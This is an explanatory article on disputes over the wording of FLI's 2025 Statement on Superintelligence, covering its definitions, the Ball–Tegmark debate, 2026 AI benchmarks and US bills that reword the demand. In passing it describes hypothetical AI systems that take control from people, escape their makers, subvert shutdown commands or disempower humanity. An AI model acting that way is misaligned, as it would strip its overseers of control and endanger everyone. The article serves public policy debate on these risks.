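# Criticisms of the Wording of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

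## What the statement said and who objected

The Statement on Superintelligence is a 30-word open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 22 October 2025. FLI is a US nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 against large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. The statement's signers call for a ban on building superintelligence until two conditions are met. Critics objected to the wording almost at once, and they and the signers have since argued about nearly every part of it.

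Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that roughly matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he applied it to any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, does not qualify because it beats every human at that task but can do nothing else. A single system that beat everyone at protein folding, law, persuasion, hacking and running a company would qualify. Much of the later dispute concerns systems that fall between these two cases.

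### The sentence and its parts

The statement first calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". This would cover building such a system, as well as selling it or releasing it to the public. The rest of the statement concerns how the ban might end. It is "not lifted before there is" agreement from both scientists and the public.

The signers want two conditions met before the ban is lifted. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (the consensus condition). "It" is the development of superintelligence, so scientists would have to agree about something nobody has done yet. The second is "strong public buy-in" (the buy-in condition), which is not defined further. Both are required, so neither scientific consensus nor public support could end the ban alone. Read strictly, even meeting both would not oblige anyone to lift it,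 since the word "before" sets only the earliest time that could happen.

The sentence does not define superintelligence, give a date or a way to measure consensus or buy-in, or specify who would impose the ban and on whom.

Some of the missing material is in the paragraph just above the statement, which FLI headed "Context". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced both texts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The context paragraph begins with the benefits of AI tools, then turns to companies that intend to build, within the coming decade, systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It then lists concerns, from the loss of people's economic usefulness and civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction.

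None of this belongs to the demand, but readers run the two together, supporters included. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the signers whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the letter "defines" superintelligence and then gave the context paragraph's phrase as the definition. Whether he was entitled to do that matters a good deal, because without the phrase the demand has no definition at all. (FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), has a definition too, with different wording.)

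FLI wrote in the last line of the context paragraph that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" that more and more experts and well-known people oppose rushing to superintelligence. In game theory, a view is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A thousand researchers might each think superintelligence is too dangerous to build but keep quiet because they believe no one else agrees. A public list of names would show them that others share their view.

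However, opposing a rush is milder than wanting a prohibition. Someone who only wants the companies to slow down would fit the purpose FLI gave but would not agree with the sentence below it.

### How it differs from the two texts of 2023

FLI's earlier open letter, of March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which followed that May, was a single sentence that proposed no policy: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2025 statement falls between the two, because it proposes a ban but leaves out the practical details, and the ban would not apply to the ordinary AI systems of the day.

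Mowshowitz also places the new statement between the pause letter and the extinction statement. He signed the extinction statement and the new one but declined to sign the pause letter. He thinks the pause letter did lasting harm because opponents used it for years afterwards to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, whether or not that person had ever wanted a pause. The Center for AI Safety was happier with the new statement's mixed approach. Its *AI Safety Newsletter* said that each of the 2023 texts either built a consensus about risk or called for a specific policy, and credited the new coalition with showing a consensus and calling for action at once.

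### The launch and the signatures

The statement was released on 22 October 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own pages disagree about the date. The press release on its website begins with the word "Today" and is dated 27 March 2026, while its index of open letters gives 22 September 2025. FLI's newsletter for that autumn, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the release date as 22 October and reproduces an FLI post from that day announcing more than 15,000 signatures. A forum user, plex (2025), also announced the launch on 22 October, in *Statement on Superintelligence*.

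The number of signatures rose quickly. It was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote his post and above 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety covered the launch. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter put it at almost 65,000 (over 65,000 in the headline). The newsletter is undated but includes a notice that three weeks remained before a 21 November deadline, which places it around the end of October. The latest figure, 134,015, comes from the institute's index of open letters, which is also undated but lists a declaration of 24 March 2026. Nearly half of those signatures therefore arrived in roughly the first ten days.

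The signature total is decent evidence that many people were willing to sign the statement, but not of how they understood it, which is what most of the dispute is about. FLI filters out spam and duplicates, checks each published signature by email, and has a team member review it. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature publicly. People could also sign through Eko, a campaigning organisation. On launch day, plex noted that this route seemed to involve less checking and to count towards the same total.

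As further evidence of support, FLI presented a US opinion poll and a list of prominent signers at the launch. The signers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

### The people in the dispute

Dean Ball shaped the argument more than any other critic. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Before that he was a senior policy adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Trump, where he helped write America's AI Action Plan, the main federal strategy document on AI. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs an interview podcast, that the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years was above 80%, maybe 90%. But he questions how dangerous it would be and whether a ban would help.

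Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI at the time of the launch, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd, since Krishnan had said he did not expect even AGI any time soon. If Krishnan is right, a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years.

The statement's defenders included Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who researches AI. He is also the president and a co-founder of FLI, so he was defending his own organisation's text. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, defended the statement at its launch. A year later, he challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI risk and followed up with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

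Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a grim and widely read forecast of AI development in 2025. He signed the statement, calling it basically common sense but not a detailed policy proposal. His group has since come closer to proposing one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, because it believes people can slow its arrival but cannot prevent it. The statement sets conditions but no date. Mowshowitz, the last of the six, writes a newsletter on AI and is both a participant in the quarrel and its main chronicler.

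They argued in two places. One was the social network X, at the launch, where Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, Krishnan joined him, and Alexander, Kokotajlo and Tegmark answered. Most of the exchange that is easy to find comes from Mowshowitz's post, which calls for some caution because he signed the statement and mostly paraphrases Ball's opening criticism. He does quote part of what came next. Ball wrote that he would have remained silent if the text had amounted to "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the idea of a ban "until proven safe". Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined the drafters included that part as a concession to win over people like Ball.

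The phrase "until proven safe" is Ball's and does not appear in the statement. The statement calls for a broad consensus among scientists, which could be easier or harder to get than proof. Still, the exchange shows that the statement's best-known critic considered the conditions its worst part, even though they look moderate compared with the rest of the text.

The other place was *Doom Debates*, a podcast about AI risk, where Tegmark and Ball met on 21 November 2025, according to the Doom Debates listing for *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). The host, Liron Shapira, used the statement almost word for word as the motion. His published transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, is the best source for Ball's views because Ball explains them himself and at length.

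Tegmark began by arguing that anyone who rejects the statement must accept companies being allowed to build superintelligence with no consensus that they can control it and no sign that people want it. Ball replied that both "ban" and "superintelligence" were vague. Tegmark then said that a law would not need to define superintelligence, and that developers of dangerous systems should have to satisfy independent experts first, as drug makers do. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had other industries' rules in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, had made a similar point in FLI's press release. Hardin quotes him as saying there that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the statement calls for a "prohibition".

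The two debaters were far apart on how great the danger was. Shapira asked each for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and Ball put his at 0.01%. Ball later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he thinks the concept is unserious, according to the introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate on another podcast. That podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, stood by his decision to sign the statement but agreed with Ball that turning it into workable policy would not be easy. Liv Boeree separately hosted Ball and Kokotajlo for what she called an "anti-debate" on AI regulation, in which she had each man make the best case for the other's view and attack his own.

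The objections from Ball, Krishnan and other critics come down to these:

- The statement has no definition of superintelligence, and Ball expects that any definition fit for a law would also ban systems that people want.
- Nobody has specified what would count as "broad scientific consensus", and Ball does not see how researchers could do the work needed to reach it under a ban.
- "Strong public buy-in" has no threshold either, and a commenter under Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever enjoyed it.
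- The word "prohibition" leaves open who would enforce the ban, and Ball and Krishnan think the answer would have to be a global organisation with almost unchecked power.
- The signers come from such different camps that their agreement may not reach beyond the sentence they signed.

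## The word "superintelligence" and its missing definition

Ball is right that the 30-word demand does not define superintelligence. But FLI did define it in the accompanying context paragraph, press release and opinion poll, and the three definitions do not cover the same systems.

### Three definitions in FLI's materials

The context paragraph describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The poll used the term "Superhuman AI" instead. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, the 2,000 respondents read a definition of it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". All three resemble Bostrom's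 2014 definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

| Text | How much of cognition | Compared with whom | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context paragraph | essentially all tasks | all humans | significantly |
| Press release | most tasks | all humans | any |
| Poll | virtually all tasks | the best human performance | significantly |
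| Bostrom (2014) | virtually all domains of interest | humans | greatly |

The biggest difference is between "most" in the press release and "essentially all" in the context paragraph. Suppose a system beat everyone at 60 out of 100 cognitive tasks but was hopeless at persuasion, long-term planning and running an organisation. It would meet the press release's definition of superintelligence but fall well short of the context paragraph's. The abilities it lacked might also be the ones it would need to take control from people, which is the danger Tegmark describes.

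Nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks. Mathematics could count as one task or as ten thousand, and the share of tasks a system has mastered changes with the count. This is a much bigger problem for a definition that requires "most" tasks than for one that requires "essentially all". The threshold for "most" is in the middle of the list, so a different way of counting can move a system across it, while "essentially all" requires a system to be good at nearly everything however the tasks are counted.

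"All humans" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the system beats each person individually, which amounts to beating the best person at each task, or that it beats everyone put together. A program could be a better mathematician than anyone alive and still get less done than the whole profession does in ten years. Shapira introduced the *Doom Debates* episode with the stronger reading, a system that surpasses the capabilities of the entire human species. The poll's phrase, "the best human performance", seems to refer to individuals, but its examples included outmaneuvering human organizations and coordinating global shipping better than human-led institutions can. Bostrom wrote only "humans", so his definition, taken literally, requires a large lead over ordinary people.

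The press release requires no margin over human performance. The context paragraph's "significantly" excludes a system that is barely ahead, but it leaves open whether to measure the lead in accuracy, speed or cost. A careful adult can count the mugs on a table correctly every time, and no machine can be significantly more accurate than that. Many cognitive tasks are this easy, so if accuracy is the only measure, the context paragraph describes something that cannot exist. A drafter would have to write "match or exceed" for the easy tasks and keep the margin for the hard ones. Bostrom's "domains" mostly avoid the problem, because a domain such as vision includes hard cases as well as easy ones.

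The signers quoted in the press release also gave the word different meanings. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, nobody could satisfy the consensus condition, because a system that scientists agreed was controllable would not be a superintelligence. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote of systems that could soon surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks", a lower bar than any of FLI's three, and he treated superintelligence as further off. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that the big companies use the word to mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and earns fortunes from advertising.

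Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which calls the proposed ban potentially dangerous, mistakenly presents the context paragraph's phrase as the statement's own definition, as Ladish did on the other side of the debate. Its version of the phrase also omits "significantly" and changes "all humans" to "humans".

The context paragraph is the best evidence of the three for what signers agreed to, since FLI printed it directly above the demand. The press release was for journalists, and the poll's respondents were not signing anything.

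### Ball's argument from the statute

In his opening statement against Tegmark, Ball argued that a ban would take effect through law, as the rules for aircraft and medicines do. A law has to specify what it forbids, so it would have to define superintelligence. Ball expects that any such definition will, in practice, also cover many systems that people would want.

Ball's example was a system that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years. It reasons about law and writes code better than anyone alive, and it speeds up AI research because computer science is one of the fields where it can run experiments. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by roughly 2030 and would not pose the risks that worry Tegmark. Later in the debate he called it GPT-7 and asked how anyone could deny that it was superintelligent,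 though he granted that it was "not like Bostromian superintelligence".

That concession weakens his argument. If the system falls short of Bostrom's definition, it also falls short of the one in FLI's context paragraph, since mathematics, science, law and code are a great deal of cognition but not essentially all of it. A ban based on that paragraph would therefore not cover Ball's GPT-7, though a ban that used the press release's "most" instead of "essentially all" might well cover it.

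So Ball's argument depends on what legislators would write, and this part of it is stronger. No regulator can test a system on essentially all cognitive tasks, least of all before it is built, as a ban on development would require. A statute would need something officials can measure earlier, and such measures tend to be cruder and broader than the concept they replace. Ball imagined that the law would end up banning the model after next. With GPT-5 as the current model, GPT-6 would be allowed, and then somebody would decide that GPT-7 was too scary.

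At least one person who wants a ban to work expects something similar. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, published in September 2025, a lawyer warns that policymakers left to define AGI on their own will choose whatever is easiest to measure, probably a cap on computing power. Companies would then work to stay under the cap while building whatever they liked.

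Drawing on his time in government, Ball also said that the AI Action Plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence partly because the many people who wrote it could not be sure they meant the same thing by those words. He borrowed a comparison from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that ten years ago it was enough to say that everyone was driving to Chicago, but closer to the city the driver needs a street and a house number. The comparison is good, but it also works against Ball, because people do set off for Chicago without the house number, and legislators began drafting their own definitions in 2026.

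Part of this dispute is about superintelligence itself, not the word. The high odds Ball gave 80,000 Hours were for "some form" of superintelligence, as his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, put it, and Ball expects a much weaker form than his opponents do. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to one of his essays, objects that he argues against an all-powerful AI when an AI merely better than people would be dangerous enough. FLI's definitions cannot settle this because they only compare performance on tasks, and the two sides disagree about whether being best at those tasks brings power over people.

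### The mathematics example in late 2026

A year after the debate, AI has done part of what Ball's example described. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

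Solving several of the most famous problems falls short of Ball's system, which had solved every outstanding one. Alpöge also guided Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast with OpenAI, which released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. None of FLI's definitions specifies whether the AI may have a human guide. A mathematician using Claude may outperform all other mathematicians even if Claude alone does not. The 377 results suggest that the guide is already unnecessary for at least some problems.

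The evidence on coding is mixed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven leading models five times on each of about 100 expert-written engineering tasks in codebases unfamiliar to the models. For 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 100% on only four tasks and both scored below 60% on 20. They also had different strengths, with scores at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks. These scores do not compare the models with people, and a skilled engineer new to a codebase might do worse. But they are hard to reconcile with a system that is better at coding than anyone.

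The models also still fail at things almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and a whole family of variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

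Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. The 85.8% therefore measures performance on known weaknesses rather than on a fair sample of easy tasks. However, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions, and its designers aimed to establish that people could solve them, regardless of how the models did.

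AI models score higher than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about where things are in a scene after something moves. On questions such as how many objects are near a given point, people were right 71.3% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 80.6% and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. The human figure is also an average, and scoring above it is far from outperforming all humans.

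The best models of late 2026 do not meet the context paragraph's definition. A system that still trips over questions any adult can answer is not significantly ahead of all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They fail the poll's definition for the same reason, although they have now done one of the things on the poll's own list, solving mathematical problems that people have struggled with for centuries. (The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, which is close enough.)

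The press release's definition is harder to apply. Because it says "most" tasks, a system could qualify even if it always miscounted mugs. Whether a system qualifies also depends on who draws up the list of tasks, which makes "most" a poor trigger for a ban. If the list were largely written exams, someone could argue that a model already beats everybody at more than half of the tasks. That argument would be much weaker if the list gave more room to teaching children, negotiating and running a business for a year. Probably no model qualifies yet, because "all humans" includes the best specialist in every field and nobody has shown a model beating them at most tasks.

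Ball worried that a definition of superintelligence would cover an AI that was a brilliant and useful mathematician, but the definition in the statement's context paragraph does not cover the AI mathematician that now exists. This supports the statement's defenders more than it supports Ball.

Ball said that a system like his GPT-7 did not seem inherently dangerous to him. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a very different reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the warning sign of dangerous AI. He reasoned that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing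 that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, though the same production line may soon get there.

Ball had listed faster AI research among his system's benefits. Yudkowsky regards it as the route to catastrophe, though his comparison implies that the finished weapon does not exist yet. If he is right, even a perfect definition of superintelligence would draw the line too late, because the dangerous work happens before anyone reaches superintelligence.

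### Tegmark's replies

Tegmark disputes that the word is unclear. In the debate he said that people take any term that becomes popular and change its meaning to suit their own purposes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had talked about superintelligence as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. Tegmark argued that the older meaning was plain. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines much smarter than people would by default take control, and in the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such machines and how they could improve themselves. Both meant machines that could do everything far better than people, including AI research, and that could build their own robot factories and manage without humans.

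I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This definition is stricter than anything FLI wrote and contains no disputable qualifiers such as "most" or "essentially".

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the word is meaningless, but it is less help to a legislator. People can agree that a system better than humans at everything is superintelligent and still disagree about systems that fall short of that. A legislator needs an operational definition that covers those systems too, one that specifies what to measure and what result counts. Ball also pointed out an inconsistency in Tegmark's argument. As a reason to hurry, Tegmark had cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who spoke of reaching superintelligence in a thousand days. Ball suggested that Altman might be one of the people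 stretching the word, in which case his forecast was no evidence about the kind of machine that Turing and Good feared. Tegmark answered that he was worried whether it took three years or ten.

Tegmark's other reply was the approval scheme modelled on drug regulation, which would not use the word "superintelligence". He says FLI left the statement vague on purpose, but he thinks such a law would be quite easy to write. It would apply to any system that plausible experts think could cause harm, and it would list the outcomes a company must rule out, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government.

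He explained the idea with thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. A law against medicines that make babies grow without arms and legs would have been a stupid response, he said, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators ask for trials that measure every side effect and then weigh the harms against the benefits. (Tegmark got the history wrong. He put the toll at over 100,000 American babies, but US regulators had refused to approve the drug, and most of the roughly 10,000 victims were in other countries. That makes the example better for him.)

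Ball responded that regulators do not ask companies to prove a negative. An aircraft manufacturer has to show positive facts about its parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a certain standard, but it does not have to prove that a plane will never crash. Ball did not see what the equivalent would be for a system that can be put to almost any use. He also expected the list of forbidden outcomes to grow to include job losses.

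Tegmark's approach avoids the word "superintelligence", but the phrase "could cause harm" raises much of the same problem. Because credible experts think ordinary chatbots can cause harm, his law would apply to many more systems than a ban on superintelligence, which Ball already feared would be too broad. It would, however, allow most of these systems after a check.

In the September 2025 post, the lawyer had already criticized defining a ban by its outcome. If a law forbids "whatever could lead to human extinction", nobody can show that a company has broken it until the extinction has happened, and then no one is left to enforce it. Courts can work with vague words in ordinary criminal law because society survives a wrong verdict. The lawyer argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by naming things that come before the disaster, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched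 uranium, or missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. For AI, the lawyer suggested, only as illustrations, the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically.

This is a strong objection to a bare ban on outcomes, but it mostly does not apply to Tegmark's proposal, because companies would have to make their case beforehand. In the debate he said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies show a system will not overthrow the government "before we launch it". FLI's statement, by contrast, would prohibit development. A check before launch would let a company build a superintelligence before showing that it is safe, which offers little protection if the worry is a system that escapes its makers. Tegmark's example of nuclear power would fix this, since by his account a company must show that the risk of a meltdown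 is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. But the regulator would then have to know which proposed AI systems need permission, and that again requires a definition of superintelligence, or at least of the systems that might lead to it.

### A scale that stops at 100%

Tegmark told Ball that useful, clear definitions already exist, and he cited a paper he had co-written. He called it "Defining Superintelligence", but its title is *A Definition of AGI*, and it measures AGI rather than superintelligence.

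*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The paper splits intelligence into ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. Each broad ability includes narrower ones with sample tasks, many adapted from tests for people. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100% and is an AGI.

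GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but only four for visual processing. Neither model earned any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The paper calls this profile "jagged". *Humanity's First Exam* found similar unevenness a year later.

The paper shows that a group of experts can take a vague term and specify what to test. This was an advance, because AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who measure it in people, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out. The paper also weakens the suggestion that words like these are too nebulous to define. But it does not set a threshold for superintelligence, because its scale ends at a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5 already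 had full marks for mathematics, where the hardest topic is calculus, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score.

Hendrycks and colleagues do define superintelligence in a list of related concepts near the end of their paper, but they use Bostrom's wording and attach no score to it. The same list includes types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One can engineer pandemic viruses, another can attack power grids, and a third, "Recursive AI", can carry out AI research without people and produce markedly better systems. A system that scores below 100% is therefore not necessarily safe.

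The score would also make a poor legal trigger. "A Definition of AGI" warns that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and be badly impaired. The paper gives its ten abilities equal weight but accepts that other weightings would be reasonable. It also expects different people to score the same system differently. That is fine for research, but a company facing a ban at a fixed score would hire its own graders.

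Extending the scale upward to cover superintelligence would require harder tasks. Many of the tasks in *A Definition of AGI* are easy for people, so they cannot separate a superintelligence from a competent adult. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework, ranks systems by the percentage of people they outperform, so its top level is clearly a system that outperforms everyone. To apply that standard, the drafter would need hard tasks, the best human result on each and a rule for how many of those results the system must beat. The closest FLI came to this was the poll's list of six examples, which gave respondents an idea of what to imagine but no result to check.

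### The objection to the concept itself

Some critics think superintelligence is the wrong thing to talk about, so no definition would satisfy them. They were already making this complaint in 2023, when FLI published its pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for an influential critique of large language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm existing systems were doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few companies.

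The same reply applies to the 2025 context paragraph, because it lists concerns about a system that nobody has built. The critics have not shown that a petition about future AI reduces the attention people give to present harms. Gordon-Levitt is a small counterexample, since he used the press release to complain about products that groom children and fill people's time with "slop".

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, rejects the concept of superintelligence outright. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he criticizes the AI companies, using the example of the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. He writes that OpenAI took AI agents of a kind that millions of programmers use with few problems, gave them dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them behind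 poor barriers. He says it did this because it was desperate to make progress on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence.

If Newport is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something that will never exist, and the harm comes from trying to build it. He and FLI could still want some of the same things. The proposed prohibition is on "development", which could include failed attempts, and the complaint in the context paragraph is about companies whose "stated goal" is superintelligence. A law could forbid pursuing that goal even if no one could reach it. But such a law would depend on what companies say they are building, and they could stop using the word and continue the same experiments.

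## How bills and declarations of 2026 reworded the demand

Ball's prediction about legal definitions was hard to test in November 2025, because he and Tegmark had only FLI's wording to argue over. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London wrote bills, and campaigners published new declarations.

### A bill that never needs the definition

On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214. The bill opens with findings, which explain why Congress is acting but have no legal force. Sanders filled them with warnings from executives and researchers, and the last is FLI's statement, complete except for its opening "We call for".

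The binding part stops companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, where they train and run their models. "Superintelligence" appears only inside quotations, so Sanders didn't have to define it. He instead defined a data centre as a site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Unlike FLI's definitions, this one could be checked by an inspector from the plans and the electricity meter before anyone trains a model there.

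The definition is measurable but broad. Its power and cooling test does not mention AI, so a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather would also be an "artificial intelligence data center". The draft has an alternative test for sites that develop or operate AI models "at scale", but gives no number for that scale.

The moratorium is also too narrow if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, because companies could keep training larger models in existing data centres. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, made a similar complaint in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. It argues that new data centres are only a means for these companies, and that policies aimed at anything other than superintelligence will predictably fail to prevent it. It would prefer a global prohibition built from conditional agreements, so that no country has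 to stop alone. Sanders's draft does address other countries, by banning exports of AI hardware to any that lack comparable laws.

He also replaced the statement's two conditions. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, shared the gains from AI with workers and kept data centres from raising household electricity bills. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. Scientists would have no say in ending it. The closest provision to public buy-in would let affected communities reject individual data centres.

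Only one of the conditions has much to do with superintelligence. It would require the federal government to approve AI products before release and make sure that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". Like the check before launch that Tegmark suggested, this approval would come after the company had built the system.

### Three wordings in three weeks

In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a direct ban. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released the text on 23 September, and its definition of superintelligence changed between those dates.

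Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two tests, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

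The performance test is much easier to meet than the description in FLI's context paragraph, which requires a system to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar lowered the bar in four places:

- A system only has to match people, where FLI's would have to be significantly better.
- The comparison is with "human" performance, which could mean an ordinary adult. FLI wrote "all humans", which includes the best specialist in every field.
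- A "broad range" of tasks is enough. FLI wanted essentially all of them.
- A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach this level. FLI has no such clause.

AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is usually called AGI, the milestone before superintelligence, so the summary would ban AGI under another name. It might well ban the leading models of late 2026 too, since they write code, solve mathematical problems and pass exams at least as well as most adults. They still make simple mistakes, such as miscounting coffee mugs, but an AI can match people across a broad range of tasks without matching them at every task.

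"Match or exceed" is good drafting for easy tasks, where no machine can do significantly better than a careful person. Sanders and Casar also applied it to hard tasks, where it does not distinguish an AI that is as good as a competent professional from one that nobody can keep up with.

The sponsors used a second wording the same day in a press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It described systems that "surpass human intelligence", a phrase that leaves out systems that only match it. It also added systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", although the summary had left such abilities for the new regulator to remove. FLI had also published inconsistent definitions, but inconsistency is more worrying in a bill with prison sentences of up to 20 years than in a petition.

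The text unveiled on 23 September set a stricter performance threshold. According to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system now has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also describe AI that "exceeds" human cognition or cognitive ability.

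| Text | Performance test | Danger test | How the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement, read with its context paragraph | significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | none | not before scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Summary of 3 September | matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | could disempower humanity | permanent |
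| Bill of 23 September, as Stan describes it | beats human performance in most domains or tasks | could destroy or disempower humanity | permanent |

FLI's press release also says "most", and in the bill too, whoever writes the list of tasks can change whether a system crosses the threshold. The bill's threshold may be easier to meet because it compares the system with a typical adult, while the press release compares it with all humans. A prosecutor would have a far better chance of proving that a model meets the bill's version, particularly if the listed tasks are written work.

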